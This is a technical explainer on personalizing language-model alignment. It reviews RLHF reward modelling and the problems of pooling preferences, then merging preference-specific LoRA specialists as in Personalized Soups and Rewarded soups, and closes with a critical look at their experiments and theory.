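# Personalized Soups: aligning language models by merging preference-specific models

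## Why one reward cannot fit everyone, and the tools for handling several

Personalized Soups is a method for fitting a large language model to one person's stated preferences. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) proposed training a separate copy of a model for each preference, such as "concise" or "friendly", and then averaging the parameters (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the copies that a user picks. *Personalized Soups* appeared as a preprint in October 2023 and as a workshop paper at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2024.

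Chatbots are usually trained with a single reward, which scores an answer without regard to who asked. Suppose a nine-year-old and someone who studies atmospheric optics both type "Why is the sky blue?" into a chatbot. The child would like two plain sentences, but the other person would like the scattering law, its derivation and the cases where it breaks down, so an answer that suits one of them fails the other.

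### How the usual training works

That training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into an assistant. People preferred the answers of their 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter model. The team first fine-tuned the model on example answers. People then compared answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which ones they preferred.

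A reward model gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, write out the standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, which ties scores to choices:

$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

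Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that leads by about 3 points is preferred 95% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ over all recorded choices. Only differences between scores matter, so nobody has to rate an answer on an absolute scale.

In the last step, the reward model replaces the human judges. The language model, called the policy here because it is a rule for choosing the next token (a word or piece of a word), writes answers, and the reward model scores each one. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) raises the probability of tokens in answers that scored better than expected and lowers it for the rest. PPO limits how much any one update can gain from changing those probabilities, and developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

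### What pooling does to opposed choices

Suppose 100 people compare the short answer about the sky with the long one. Fifty are beginners, who choose the short answer 95% of the time, and fifty are specialists, who choose the long one 95% of the time. A reward model fitted only to the beginners would score the short answer 2.9 points higher (the natural logarithm of 95/5), and one fitted only to the specialists would score the long answer higher by the same margin. In the pooled data each answer wins half the comparisons, so the best-fitting gap is zero. The reward then doesn't push PPO toward either answer for either group, and 100 indifferent people would have produced the same gap. Lee and colleagues make the same point with one user who likes formal answers and another who likes casual ones.

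An uneven split is worse for the smaller group. With 60 beginners and 40 specialists, the short answer wins 59% of comparisons, and its reward is 0.36 points higher. Because PPO maximizes reward, even this small lead matters. With enough training and a weak penalty on drift, the model gives everyone the short answer, including the 40 specialists, who would reject it 95% of the time.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when the reward model's input omits something that shapes people's choices, such as who they are, the fitted reward ranks answers by Borda count rather than majority rule. Borda count is a voting rule that ranks each answer by its average share of wins against the alternatives. Suppose the example also includes a medium-length answer, and 60 people rank the three short, medium, long while 40 rank them medium,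 long, short. The short answer beats each rival by 60 to 40, so its average share is 60%. The medium answer gets 40% against the short one and 100% against the long one, an average of 70%. The reward model therefore ranks the medium answer first, even though 60 of the 100 people prefer the short one, and it does so only because the options include a long answer that nobody ranked first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known defects that preference training inherits from the Borda rule.

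Collecting more data does not help, since the proof already assumes an unlimited supply. Better annotators would not help much either. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that preference labels are judgments made under particular instructions, cultural habits and time pressure, and that two reasonable people may disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a case where using one reward for everyone could harm some users. A chatbot advises school students on college admissions, and most of the customers who rate its answers come from well-off families and have little use for information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which benefits the majority slightly but means that students who need the grant may never hear of it.

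### Whether to personalize at all

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026), a position paper from June, argues against pooling preferences because the average user for whom RLHF optimizes may not exist. If three independent questions each split people 60 to 40, only about 22% side with the majority on all three. Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% for personalized models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized language tasks. Critics object that hundreds of millions of people already seem content. Gârbacea replies that these users have had nothing personalized to compare with, and that overall satisfaction hides the people a model serves badly. That seems right, but the reply on manipulation is weaker. Critics worry that a model with a detailed profile of its user could exploit it, and Gârbacea answers that uniform models also manipulate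 people, by making them more alike. This uses "manipulate" too loosely, because a uniform model has no profile to exploit. The paper's proposal to limit personalization is more persuasive. Tone, length and level of expertise could vary freely, value-laden topics only with safeguards, and factual accuracy and safety not at all.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) had already proposed limits on personalization in *Personalisation within bounds*. They also criticize pooling preferences, describing a "tyranny of the crowdworker" in which a small group of paid raters, often fewer than 100 and mostly in the United States, sets the norms for everyone. But they expect personalized models to reinforce people's biases, foster dependence, require intimate data and, across a society, deepen polarization. Some of these harms come from the same close fit that produces the benefits, since users may come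 to rely on a model that suits them very well. They propose three tiers of control, in which the model's provider blocks illegal content, providers of models and applications may add their own rules, and users decide the rest. No tier can override the one above it. They concede that anyone with the skill and computing power can adapt an openly released model and skip the upper tiers. In a peer-reviewed successor, *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) keep the legal and organizational limits. They give style and reading complexity as examples of what users could control completely, because such choices create few risks for others.

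Later work by three of the same authors complicates that last judgment, suggesting that tone is less trivial than it looks, at least for risks to the users themselves. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran two randomized trials with 3,534 people in all, using versions of one model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. In the larger trial, participants talked with their version every weekday for four weeks. They rated the warm versions 7 points more engaging on a 100-point scale but no more helpful, and the engagement advantage shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Sadness at parting from the model was nonetheless 6 points higher with the warm versions, and a month of using them brought no detectable gain in emotional or social health.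 Giving the model a memory of earlier chats, which sounds more intrusive than a change of tone, had mostly null effects. The researchers assigned the tone instead of letting people choose it, and their warm versions went well beyond friendliness, simulating emotion and claiming lived experience.

### Several rewards at once

If one reward cannot represent opposed wishes, the natural step is to keep several. Multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) does this by giving each aim its own reward and looking for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes a weighted sum:

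$$\max_\pi \; w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

Here $r_1$ might score conciseness and $r_2$ informativeness, and each weight sets how much that aim counts. Jang and colleagues point out that if the weights stay fixed throughout training, the problem is an ordinary single-objective one, because the weighted sum gives one number per answer and PPO optimizes it like any other reward. They suggest that ordinary RLHF may already amount to this, with equal weights on the qualities that annotators generally like. The multi-objective form becomes useful when the weights can vary between users.

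Changing the weights on the rewards changes which model scores best overall. Suppose four models have these average scores for conciseness and informativeness, in that order: A (0.9, 0.2), B (0.6, 0.6), C (0.2, 0.9) and D (0.5, 0.4). B beats D on both, so nobody who cares only about these two qualities should choose D. A, B and C form the Pareto front, the set of models where switching to another gains on one reward only by losing on the other. Equal weights select B, while a user who puts 90% of the weight on conciseness gets A. Training with fixed weights produces only one model on the front, so personalization needs a way to reach many points on it without much computation.

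Weighted sums can miss models on the front. If B scored (0.5, 0.5), it would still be on the front, since no other model matches it on both scores. But A or C would have a higher total whatever the weights, so a user who wanted B's compromise could not get it by adjusting the weights.

### Six preferences and eight users

Jang and colleagues call their version of the problem reinforcement learning from personalized human feedback (RLPHF). The aim is to align a model with a chosen combination of preferences, even where these conflict with what other people choose. They use three preference dimensions, each with two opposed options:

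| Dimension | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | An elementary school student can easily understand it | Only a PhD student in the field could understand it |
| Informativeness | Concise and to the point | Very informative, with no background missing |
| Style | Friendly, witty and humorous, like a close friend | Unfriendly |

That makes six preferences. A simulated user takes one option from each row, so there are eight possible users, from AAA to BBB. The nine-year-old is AAA, and the specialist is BBA or BBB, depending on whether they prefer a friendly or unfriendly tone. The two options in each row conflict by design, but options from different rows can also conflict. For example, an ABA user wants an answer that a child can follow but that leaves out no background. The "unfriendly" option seems more like a convenient opposite for an experiment than something many people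 request.

The user declares these preferences, and the system infers nothing. Jang and colleagues present this as giving users control over both the text and how much personal information they reveal. It also helps because there tends to be little data about any one person. In PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models, Lee and colleagues count an average of 5.7 conversations per user. Declaring preferences also lowers one of the risks above, because Kirk and colleagues consider profiling more likely when a system picks up traits implicitly. However, users can choose only from a fixed set of preferences. They may want things that the set doesn't include, or change their minds, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge.

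Training a model for each combination of preferences also soon becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows. Ten dimensions with two options each would have only 20 options but 1,024 combinations.

### Adapters and merging

Two techniques make it practical to train one model per option and combine them later. The first, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), reduces the number of parameters that must be trained and stored for each model. A language model consists largely of big matrices of parameters. LoRA leaves each matrix $W$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, so the adapted model uses $W + BA$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices are 8 numbers wide, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4%. The additions, together called an adapter, are small enough to store in bulk. Gârbacea cites a system, S-LoRA,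 that serves thousands of adapters from a single graphics processor.

Parameter merging turns several trained copies into one model. Each copy here is a specialist, trained on a single preference, and the merged model takes a weighted average of their parameters, position by position. If one parameter is 0.62 in the "concise" specialist and 0.44 in the "friendly" one, an equal merge sets it to 0.53. The weights in this average are the merge coefficients, and they sum to 1. When all the specialists are adapters on the same base model, the base passes through unchanged and only the additions mix:

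$$\sum_i w_i\,(W + B_i A_i) = W + \sum_i w_i\, B_i A_i$$

The "soup" in the name comes from model soups, a technique that Wortsman and colleagues published in 2022. They averaged the parameters of several fine-tuned copies of one model and gained accuracy, and the merged model took no more compute to run than a single copy. Merging needs no further training, so a user could in principle change the mix of models from one question to the next. But the merged model may not work well, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, and averaging two working models can easily produce a broken one.

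## How Personalized Soups was built and what its experiments found

Jang and colleagues built their specialists on Tulu-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA-7B on a mixture of public instruction datasets. They used 10,000 prompts from one of those datasets, GPT4-Alpaca, throughout training. It was unclear whether averaging three specialists would produce a model that followed all three preferences at once or just a worse model.

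### From 10,000 prompts to six specialists

The first stage produced comparisons for each preference. A larger model, Tulu-30B, wrote two answers to a prompt that also stated the preference as an instruction, such as "Generate a response that is concise and to the point". GPT-4 then chose the answer that better fitted that one preference, and no person labelled any of the training data. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) reused the comparisons in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* and counted between 8,239 and 9,356 for each preference after removing duplicates.

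The second stage turned these choices into rewards. Both answers in a pair follow the same instruction, so a reward model that sees only such pairs learns to tell a concise answer from a slightly more concise one, and may never meet a rambling one. Jang and colleagues found that PPO was less robust with rewards of this kind. For each prompt they therefore added a neutral answer and a negative one (presumably one written without any stated preference and one written for the opposite preference), and trained on four comparisons:

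1. the positive answer that GPT-4 chose, over the other positive answer;
2. a positive answer over the neutral one;
3. a positive answer over the negative one;
4. the neutral answer over the negative one.

GPT-4 judged only the first comparison. The other three depend on the assumption that Tulu-30B followed its instruction, which seems safe for "concise" but less safe for "only a PhD student could understand".

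In the third stage, PPO trained a separate copy of Tulu-7B for each preference, updating only a LoRA adapter and using only that preference's reward. One pass through the prompts produced six specialist models. A user who wants elementary, informative and friendly answers (ABA) gets the average of those three specialists. *Orchestrating LLMs with Different Personalizations* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2024), which rebuilt the pipeline as a baseline, describes the merge as uniform, so each adapter has a weight of one third. The merged model therefore keeps the whole change to a parameter if all three adapters change it by the same amount, but only a third of the change if just one adapter makes it.

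### The merged model still gets the instructions

The merged model receives the user's preferences through both its prompt and its parameters. In *RLPHF*, the code that Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) released, the example command for P-Soups loads three specialists and passes in a prompt that states all three preferences. Zhou and colleagues also merged first and then prompted.

One of the baselines, preference prompting, gives the same instructions to plain Tulu-7B. P-Soups adds specialist training and merging, so the gap between the two methods measures what those steps contribute. A win over a Tulu-7B that received no preferences could come entirely from the prompt.

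Jang and colleagues do not report testing the merged model without the instructions, which would have shown how much of each preference remains after averaging. Another useful control would be to keep the prompt but merge the wrong specialists, such as "PhD student", "concise" and "unfriendly" for the ABA user. If the answers were just as good, the training would have made Tulu-7B better at following style instructions in general, and picking specialists for each user would be unnecessary.

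### P-MORL and the cost argument

The experiments mainly compare P-Soups with Prompted-MORL (P-MORL), which Jang and colleagues also designed. P-MORL trains a single model on all eight preference combinations. Each training prompt includes three preferences, one per dimension. The reward model scores the model's answer three times, once with each preference in its input, and PPO maximizes the mean score. For example, an answer for the ABA user that scores 1.2 for simplicity, 0.3 for informativeness and 0.9 for friendliness earns a reward of 0.8. The next prompt may include the opposite preferences, so the prompt in effect determines which weights in the multi-objective sum are on or off.

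Jang and colleagues got better results here with one shared reward model than with a separate one for each preference. They suspect that separate models score on different scales, which makes their scores hard to add. P-Soups avoids this problem during training because each specialist maximizes only one reward.

*Personalized Soups* argues that the training P-MORL requires grows exponentially with the number of preference dimensions, while the training P-Soups requires grows linearly. The difference is small with the three dimensions used in the experiments, where P-Soups needs six specialist models and P-MORL has to cover eight preference combinations, but it grows as dimensions are added.

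This comparison assumes that P-MORL must be trained on every combination, which is doubtful. P-MORL is one model regardless of the number of combinations, and it receives the preferences as ordinary text. A model trained on "concise" with "friendly" and "concise" with "PhD student" might well handle all three together. Jang and colleagues could have tested this by leaving a combination or two out of training, but they trained on all eight. Their case is better for preferences added later, because P-Soups needs one new specialist for each and can keep the old ones unchanged, while P-MORL needs more training of the whole model.

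### How the judges scored answers

For the test, Jang and colleagues picked 50 open-ended questions from the Koala evaluation set, such as "Why does warmth make you feel tired?", and removed any wording that asked for a particular level of answer. With eight simulated users, this gives 400 comparisons for each pair of methods.

A judge compares two answers on each of the user's three preferences separately. An answer scores +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, and it wins the comparison if its total is positive and loses if it is negative. Suppose the ABA user's judge finds the P-Soups answer easier for a child than the P-MORL answer (+1), less informative (−1) and friendlier (+1). The total is +1, so P-Soups wins. If the two answers were equally friendly, the total would be 0, and the win rate would exclude the comparison as a tie. Because the scores ignore margins, an answer that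 is much harder for a child to understand still wins if it is slightly friendlier and slightly more informative.

GPT-4 judged all 400 comparisons for each pair of methods. Twenty-four crowdworkers judged 240, or 30 for each simulated user. They could also mark both answers as bad, which counted as a tie, so win rates don't show how often this happened. In the comparisons between P-Soups and P-MORL, ties made up 36% of the crowdworkers' verdicts and 18% of GPT-4's.

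### Win rates

The experiments compared six methods: P-Soups, P-MORL, preference prompting, the unmodified Tulu-7B, ordinary RLHF and multi-task training. For ordinary RLHF, GPT-4 had chosen the generally better answer. Multi-task training taught one model to imitate the answers that GPT-4 had picked for all six preferences. The table gives each method's average win rate against the other five, in percent. The last column is recalculated from the wins and losses that Jang and colleagues list in their appendix.

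| Method | GPT-4 | Crowdworkers, as published | Crowdworkers, from the appendix totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-Soups | 55.23 | 55.29 | 54.23 |
| Multi-task training | 52.99 | 52.20 | 57.54 |
| P-MORL | 52.49 | 58.70 | 57.16 |
| Preference prompting | 51.68 | 44.74 | 47.35 |
| Untouched Tulu-7B | 44.04 | 42.36 | 41.10 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.57 | 46.71 | 42.61 |

P-Soups ranks first when GPT-4 is the judge, and P-MORL ranks first in the published human results. Jang and colleagues acknowledge the discrepancy and call P-Soups competitive with P-MORL. The direct comparisons are too small to support a stronger conclusion. GPT-4 preferred P-Soups to P-MORL by 174 wins to 154 (53.0% for P-Soups), while the crowdworkers preferred P-MORL by 86 to 67 (43.8% for P-Soups). If the two methods are equally good, the share of wins in $n$ decided comparisons varies by chance with a standard error of $50/\sqrt{n}$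 percentage points, which is 2.8 points for GPT-4 and 4.0 for the crowdworkers. The results are therefore 1.1 and 1.5 standard errors from an even split, and chance could easily produce differences of that size. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because this calculation treats the comparisons as independent even though each question recurs for eight users.

P-Soups beat preference prompting 176 to 144 with GPT-4 as judge. This 55.0% win rate is 1.8 standard errors above an even split, which is suggestive but below the usual threshold of about two. The published human win rate is much higher, at 62.5%, but the appendix lists 92 wins and 75 losses for the same comparison, which is a 55.1% win rate, only 1.3 standard errors above an even split. So the best evidence that merging adds something to prompting depends on which of the two human-evaluation tables is right.

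The unmodified Tulu-7B was given no preferences, yet it won 40% of its comparisons with P-Soups, excluding ties, when GPT-4 was the judge. That is about twice its share in Zhou and colleagues' replication, so some of these numbers may depend heavily on details of the setup.

### Human results that do not add up

For ten of the fifteen pairs of methods, the published human win rate differs from the one implied by the win and loss totals in the paper's appendix. The main table gives ordinary RLHF a 52.73% win rate against preference prompting, but the appendix totals of 82 wins and 98 losses imply 45.56%. Those totals are also inconsistent with the appendix's counts for the eight simulated users, which add up to 114 wins and 66 losses, or 63%.

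Some of these errors affect the conclusions. Jang and colleagues conclude that both of their reinforcement-learning methods outperform multi-task training, which involves only imitation. But in the appendix totals, multi-task training has the highest average of all six methods among human judges, just ahead of P-MORL. They also present merging's win over multi-task training as notable, because earlier work had treated multi-task training as the upper limit for merged models. P-Soups did beat it with both kinds of judge, by 174 to 152 and by 78 to 65, but each margin is only a little over one standard error. Merging seems to have performed about as well as training on all the preferences together.

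### What the judges could not measure

Jang and colleagues assigned the criteria, so none of the judges reported their own tastes. A crowdworker who likes long, friendly answers had to reward a short, unfriendly one when the simulated user wanted it. The experiments therefore measured how well a model follows three instructions about style. They didn't test whether people who choose their own preferences would be happier with the result, which is the question personalization is supposed to address.

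GPT-4 chose the answers used to train the reward models and also judged the finished systems. *CLIPer* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of judge can matter. Its method, also called CLIPer, uses a small classifier to steer Tulu-7B's choice of each token, and the paper compares it with specialists on the same six preferences. CLIPer won 75% of comparisons when Jang and colleagues' reward model was the judge, but only 41% when a small version of GPT-4 was. Su and colleagues explain that their classifier had learned from the reward model's rankings, while the specialists' training went back to GPT-4's choices. This is not a sharp distinction, because the reward model had itself learned from GPT-4. Still, a difference of 34 points between judges is a reason to treat a lead of 3 or 5 points cautiously.

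Another flaw is that Jang and colleagues used the 50 test questions to choose which saved version of the model to evaluate. They measured the average reward on these questions repeatedly during PPO and kept the version that scored highest. This gives the trained methods an advantage over preference prompting and the untouched model, which had no versions to choose from. It probably matters less when comparing P-Soups with P-MORL, since both benefited. Using a separate set of questions to choose versions would have avoided the problem.

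### General helpfulness

Training for particular styles might make answers less useful in other ways. To test this, Jang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the same methods again on general helpfulness, ignoring users' preferences. Ordinary RLHF did best. P-Soups, P-MORL and multi-task training performed about as well as Tulu-7B without further training, and so without the general improvement RLHF brought. Preference prompting did clearly worse.

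Some of that loss is inevitable, because half the simulated users wanted unfriendly answers and half wanted answers that only a PhD student could follow, and a judge looking for general helpfulness should mark both down. But P-Soups stayed closer to the level of the untouched model than prompting did, even though both methods receive the same instructions. This suggests that the specialist training made a difference.

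The published sample answers are less encouraging. Jang and colleagues print P-Soups answers to the question "Is a banana a fruit or a herb" for a range of users. The elementary, concise and friendly version includes the advice "Don't be a herhang goiter, just eat the banana!" One of the unfriendly versions ends by cheerfully offering more help. The facts also change with the style. Most versions call the banana a fruit, one denies that it is either a fruit or a herb, and an expert version makes it a herb "rather than a fruit". Gârbacea's proposed limits would let tone vary between users but never factual accuracy, and in these answers both varied. The errors may not come from merging, since a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 made plenty of mistakes without it, and there are no P-MORL answers to the same question for comparison.

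### Adding preferences

To test how the methods handle new preferences, Jang and colleagues added two options to the style dimension, "sassy" and "sarcastic", which made 16 combinations. For P-Soups, they trained two new specialist models and kept the existing six. They retrained P-MORL on all 16 combinations. With GPT-4 as judge, P-Soups beat P-MORL in 59.06% of comparisons, excluding ties. If the team used all 50 questions for each combination and ties were about as common as before, the standard error is around 2 points, which would make this P-Soups' clearest lead over P-MORL in the experiments. Crowdworkers did not repeat the test, and in the main experiment they had slightly favored P-MORL.

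The new options widened one dimension, so each user still needed only three specialists. The efficiency argument for merging is about adding dimensions, which dilutes each specialist further. With ten dimensions and equal coefficients, each adapter would enter the merge at a tenth of its trained size. Su and colleagues' results suggest that dilution may already matter with three. With the small GPT-4 model as judge, CLIPer won 41% of comparisons against single specialists, 47% against merges of two and 57% against merges of three. Its win rate against preference prompting stayed between 50% and 54% throughout, so the merged models were probably getting weaker, rather than CLIPer getting much better.

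## Rewarded soups: the same averaging step and the theory behind it

Rame, Couairon and colleagues proposed averaging language models trained on different rewards in *Rewarded soups* (June 2023), four months before *Personalized Soups*. They also worked out conditions under which such an average is as good as a model trained on the combined rewards, which Jang and colleagues did not attempt.

### One training run per reward

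Rewarded soups starts from a single model that already follows instructions. Reinforcement learning then trains one copy of it for each reward. With two rewards, this gives specialists with parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and the merged model is

$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_1 + \lambda\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

Moving $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 gradually turns one specialist into the other, so two training runs yield a continuous range of models. The value of $\lambda$ can be chosen after training. Rame and colleagues suggest either using the user's preference weights directly or trying several values and keeping the one that scores best on held-out examples.

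Rewarded Soups compares merging with ordinary MORL, which trains a new model for every weighting of the rewards, rather than with a single prompted model like P-MORL.

### Connectivity and coverage

Nothing guarantees that the models between $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ work at all, so Rame and colleagues state two working hypotheses. Write $R_k(\theta)$ for the average score of model $\theta$ on reward $k$. The connectivity hypothesis is that, for every reward and for all coefficients that are at least 0 and sum to 1,

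$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i\Big) \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i).$$

A merged model scores at least the average of the specialists' scores, weighted as in the merge. If the "concise" specialist scores 0.9 for conciseness and the "friendly" one scores 0.3, their equal merge should score at least 0.6. This is a fairly low bar. Choosing one of the two specialists at random to answer each question would also average 0.6, but it wouldn't be much use to someone who wants every answer to be both concise and friendly.

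The hypothesis extends an earlier finding called linear mode connectivity. When two networks are fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, performance usually stays high along the straight line between them in parameter space, which is usually not true of networks trained separately from scratch. Fine-tuning changes the parameters only slightly, and over such short distances a network's output changes almost linearly with its parameters. Averaging the specialists' parameters therefore gives nearly the same predictions as averaging their predictions, with an error that grows as the square of the distance between the specialists. Longer training could increase that distance and make merging work less well, but merging still worked when Rame and colleagues doubled the training time for news summaries and image captions.

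The coverage hypothesis is much stronger: for any model on the Pareto front, some merge of the specialists gets the same score on every reward. Lemma 1 in the paper assumes the coverage hypothesis. Suppose a user's own reward is a weighted sum, $\hat R = \sum_i \hat\mu_i R_i$, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Then there are coefficients $\lambda_i$ for which $\sum_i \lambda_i\theta_i$ is optimal for $\hat R$.

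The proof starts with a model that maximizes the weighted sum. This model must be on the Pareto front, because any model that beat it on every reward would have a higher total. By the hypothesis, some merge matches this model's scores, so that merge also maximizes the weighted sum. The lemma doesn't give the values of the $\lambda_i$, and they need not equal the user's weights $\hat\mu_i$.

### Summaries and a four-reward assistant

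The language experiments used LLaMA-7B, the base model of Tulu-7B, with LoRA adapters and PPO. Two of them trained it to summarize Reuters news stories and Reddit posts in at most 32 tokens, with one reward model for completeness and another for faithfulness to the source. In one published example, about mobs in Malawi attacking suspected vampires, the completeness specialist's summary mentions the killings and the reaction of the United Nations and the US embassy, but is cut off mid-sentence by the token limit. The faithfulness specialist's summary is only "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death." As $\lambda$ rises, summaries from the merged models tend to become shorter and less detailed, but they stay grammatical.

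Rame and colleagues measured each method's front by its hypervolume, which they define as the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better. Merging scored 0.367 on news, about 8% worse than MORL's 0.340, and 1.176 on Reddit posts, about 1% better than MORL's 1.186. Merging needed only two training runs, while MORL needed one for every weighting. The models are long out of date, but these results were early signs that merging could come close to MORL on language tasks.

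Rewarded Soups also merged four assistant models, each trained on a different reward model, in equal parts, and the merged model balanced all four rewards. This shows less than it seems to, because all four reward models scored answers on whether they were adequate, and three were versions of the DeBERTa architecture.

Merging did worse when the rewards had less in common. In image generation, it beat MORL on two rewards for aesthetic quality. MORL scored higher when Rame and colleagues added a reward for avoiding unsafe images, a reward that tended to favor low-quality pictures. They acknowledge that merging is likely to do worse when rewards are fully opposed.

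### When the best model is not on the line

Two small examples show what can go wrong. They use losses, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and each specialist has zero loss on its own task.

Take a model with one parameter, $x$, and losses $x^2$ and $4(x-1)^2$. The specialists are at 0 and 1. A user who cares equally about both wants to minimize

$$\tfrac12 x^2 + 2(x-1)^2,$$

which is smallest at $x = 0.8$, where it equals 0.4. The right coefficient for the specialist at 1 is therefore 0.8, although the user's weight is 0.5. Merging with the preference weights gives $x = 0.5$ and a loss of 0.625. The cause is that one loss is four times as steep, so the same distance from its optimum costs four times as much. The specialists themselves are fine, since the best model lies on the line between them. An appendix to *Rewarded soups* proves that this holds whenever each reward is quadratic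 and falls off equally fast in every direction. The best coefficients are then proportional to the preference weight times the steepness, which here gives 0.5 to 2, or 0.2 and 0.8.

With two parameters, changing the coefficient may not be enough to reach the best model. Let the losses be $a^2 + 4b^2$ and $4(a-1)^2 + (b-1)^2$, which puts the specialists at (0, 0) and (1, 1). Every merge then has $a = b$, and the best one for equal weights is (0.5, 0.5), with a loss of 1.25 on each task. The point (0.8, 0.2) has a loss of 0.8 on each, but no coefficient reaches it. The connectivity hypothesis is true in this example, since the merge's loss is below the specialists' average of 2.5 on each task, but the coverage hypothesis is false because a model off the line beats the merge on both tasks.

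The same appendix bounds how large this shortfall can be. Suppose the rewards are quadratic and the parameters don't interact. Let $M$ be the largest ratio between the two rewards' steepness along any one parameter, and let $\Delta$ be the amount each specialist loses on the other's reward, taken as equal for both. For a user who puts weight $\mu$ on one of the rewards, the best merge falls short of the best model by at most

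$$\frac{\mu^2(1-\mu)^2(M-1)^2}{\mu(1-\mu)(M-1)^2 + M}\,\Delta.$$

In the two-parameter example, $M = 4$, $\Delta = 5$ and $\mu = 0.5$, so the bound is 0.45, exactly the gap between 1.25 and 0.8. The bound would fall to 0.14 with $M = 2$ and to zero with $M = 1$, where merging is optimal. As $M$ grows, the bound approaches 1.25, the merged model's entire loss. Using a separate coefficient for each parameter (0.8 for $a$ and 0.2 for $b$) would remove the gap, but this requires estimating each parameter's steepness, which is hard in a network with billions of parameters.

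### Two ways to average an adapter

Personalized Soups and Rewarded soups both trained LoRA adapters, which can be averaged in two ways that may give different results. Averaging the models means averaging the adapters' products $BA$, but a program could also average the $B$ matrices and the $A$ matrices separately and multiply the results. For example, suppose the matrices are single numbers, with $B = 2$ and $A = 3$ in one adapter and $B = 4$ and $A = 1$ in the other. The products are 6 and 4, which average 5, but the averaged factors are 3 and 2, whose product is 6.

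The discrepancy can be much larger. Adapters with factors (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both add 6 to the base model, but their averaged factors are zero, so the merged model would lose a change that both adapters make. In an equal merge of three adapters, averaging the factors gives each specialist's own product a weight of one ninth instead of one third. The other six ninths go to products that pair one specialist's $B$ with another's $A$, although those matrices were not trained together. The discrepancy is smaller if the specialists' $A$ matrices started from the same random values and changed little in training.

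The merging formula in *Personalized Soups* averages whole policies, which would mean averaging products. The usage instructions for the code that Jang and colleagues released list only the three folders to be merged, which is compatible with either procedure. So neither the formula nor the instructions establish which procedure produced the published results.

Averaging products does not guarantee success either. Jeong, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Preference-Aligned LoRA Merging*, merged adapters for eight image-classification tasks. Task arithmetic, a standard method that adds up scaled versions of the specialists' changes, kept on average 63.8% of the specialists' accuracy, and only 41.8% for traffic signs. Their own method, which weights directions within the adapters separately, kept 76.3% on average. Digits, traffic signs and satellite photographs have much less in common than tone and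 length, so merging style preferences would probably lead to smaller losses.

### Later tests of merging

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, found a theoretical reason to combine the specialists' outputs instead of their parameters. When training penalizes drift from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the usual way, the ideal specialist for reward $R_i$ gives an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability

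$$\pi_i(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R_i(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Raise each specialist's probability to the power of the user's weight $w_i$ and multiply them together. The exponents add up to $\sum_i w_i R_i/\beta$, so the product is proportional to what the ideal model for the weighted reward would give. Here the preference weights really are the right coefficients. Averaging parameters has no such identity behind it, and Shi and colleagues prove that the ideal model is not guaranteed to be among the merges.

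Their method approximates this rule by applying it one token at a time, and it has to run every specialist for each token. With Llama 2 7B models trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, and equal weights on the three, it achieved 12.8% more total reward than merging.

That advantage nearly disappeared in another team's tests. *Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on three pairs of rewards by hypervolume, where higher is better. Rewarded soups scored 1.06, 1.12 and 0.61, and combining outputs scored 1.08, 1.09 and 0.62.

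Their own proposal, Bone Soup, keeps the merging step but changes the specialists. Each one trains on a mixture of rewards, for example 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness, with the proportions reversed for the other. A user who wants exactly 70/30 gets one of these models unmerged, and other users get coefficients worked out from the mixtures. Xie and colleagues report the following hypervolumes:

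| Rewards | Rewarded soups | Bone Soup |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| Helpful and humorous | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Reddit summaries: faithful and preferred | 0.61 | 1.12 |

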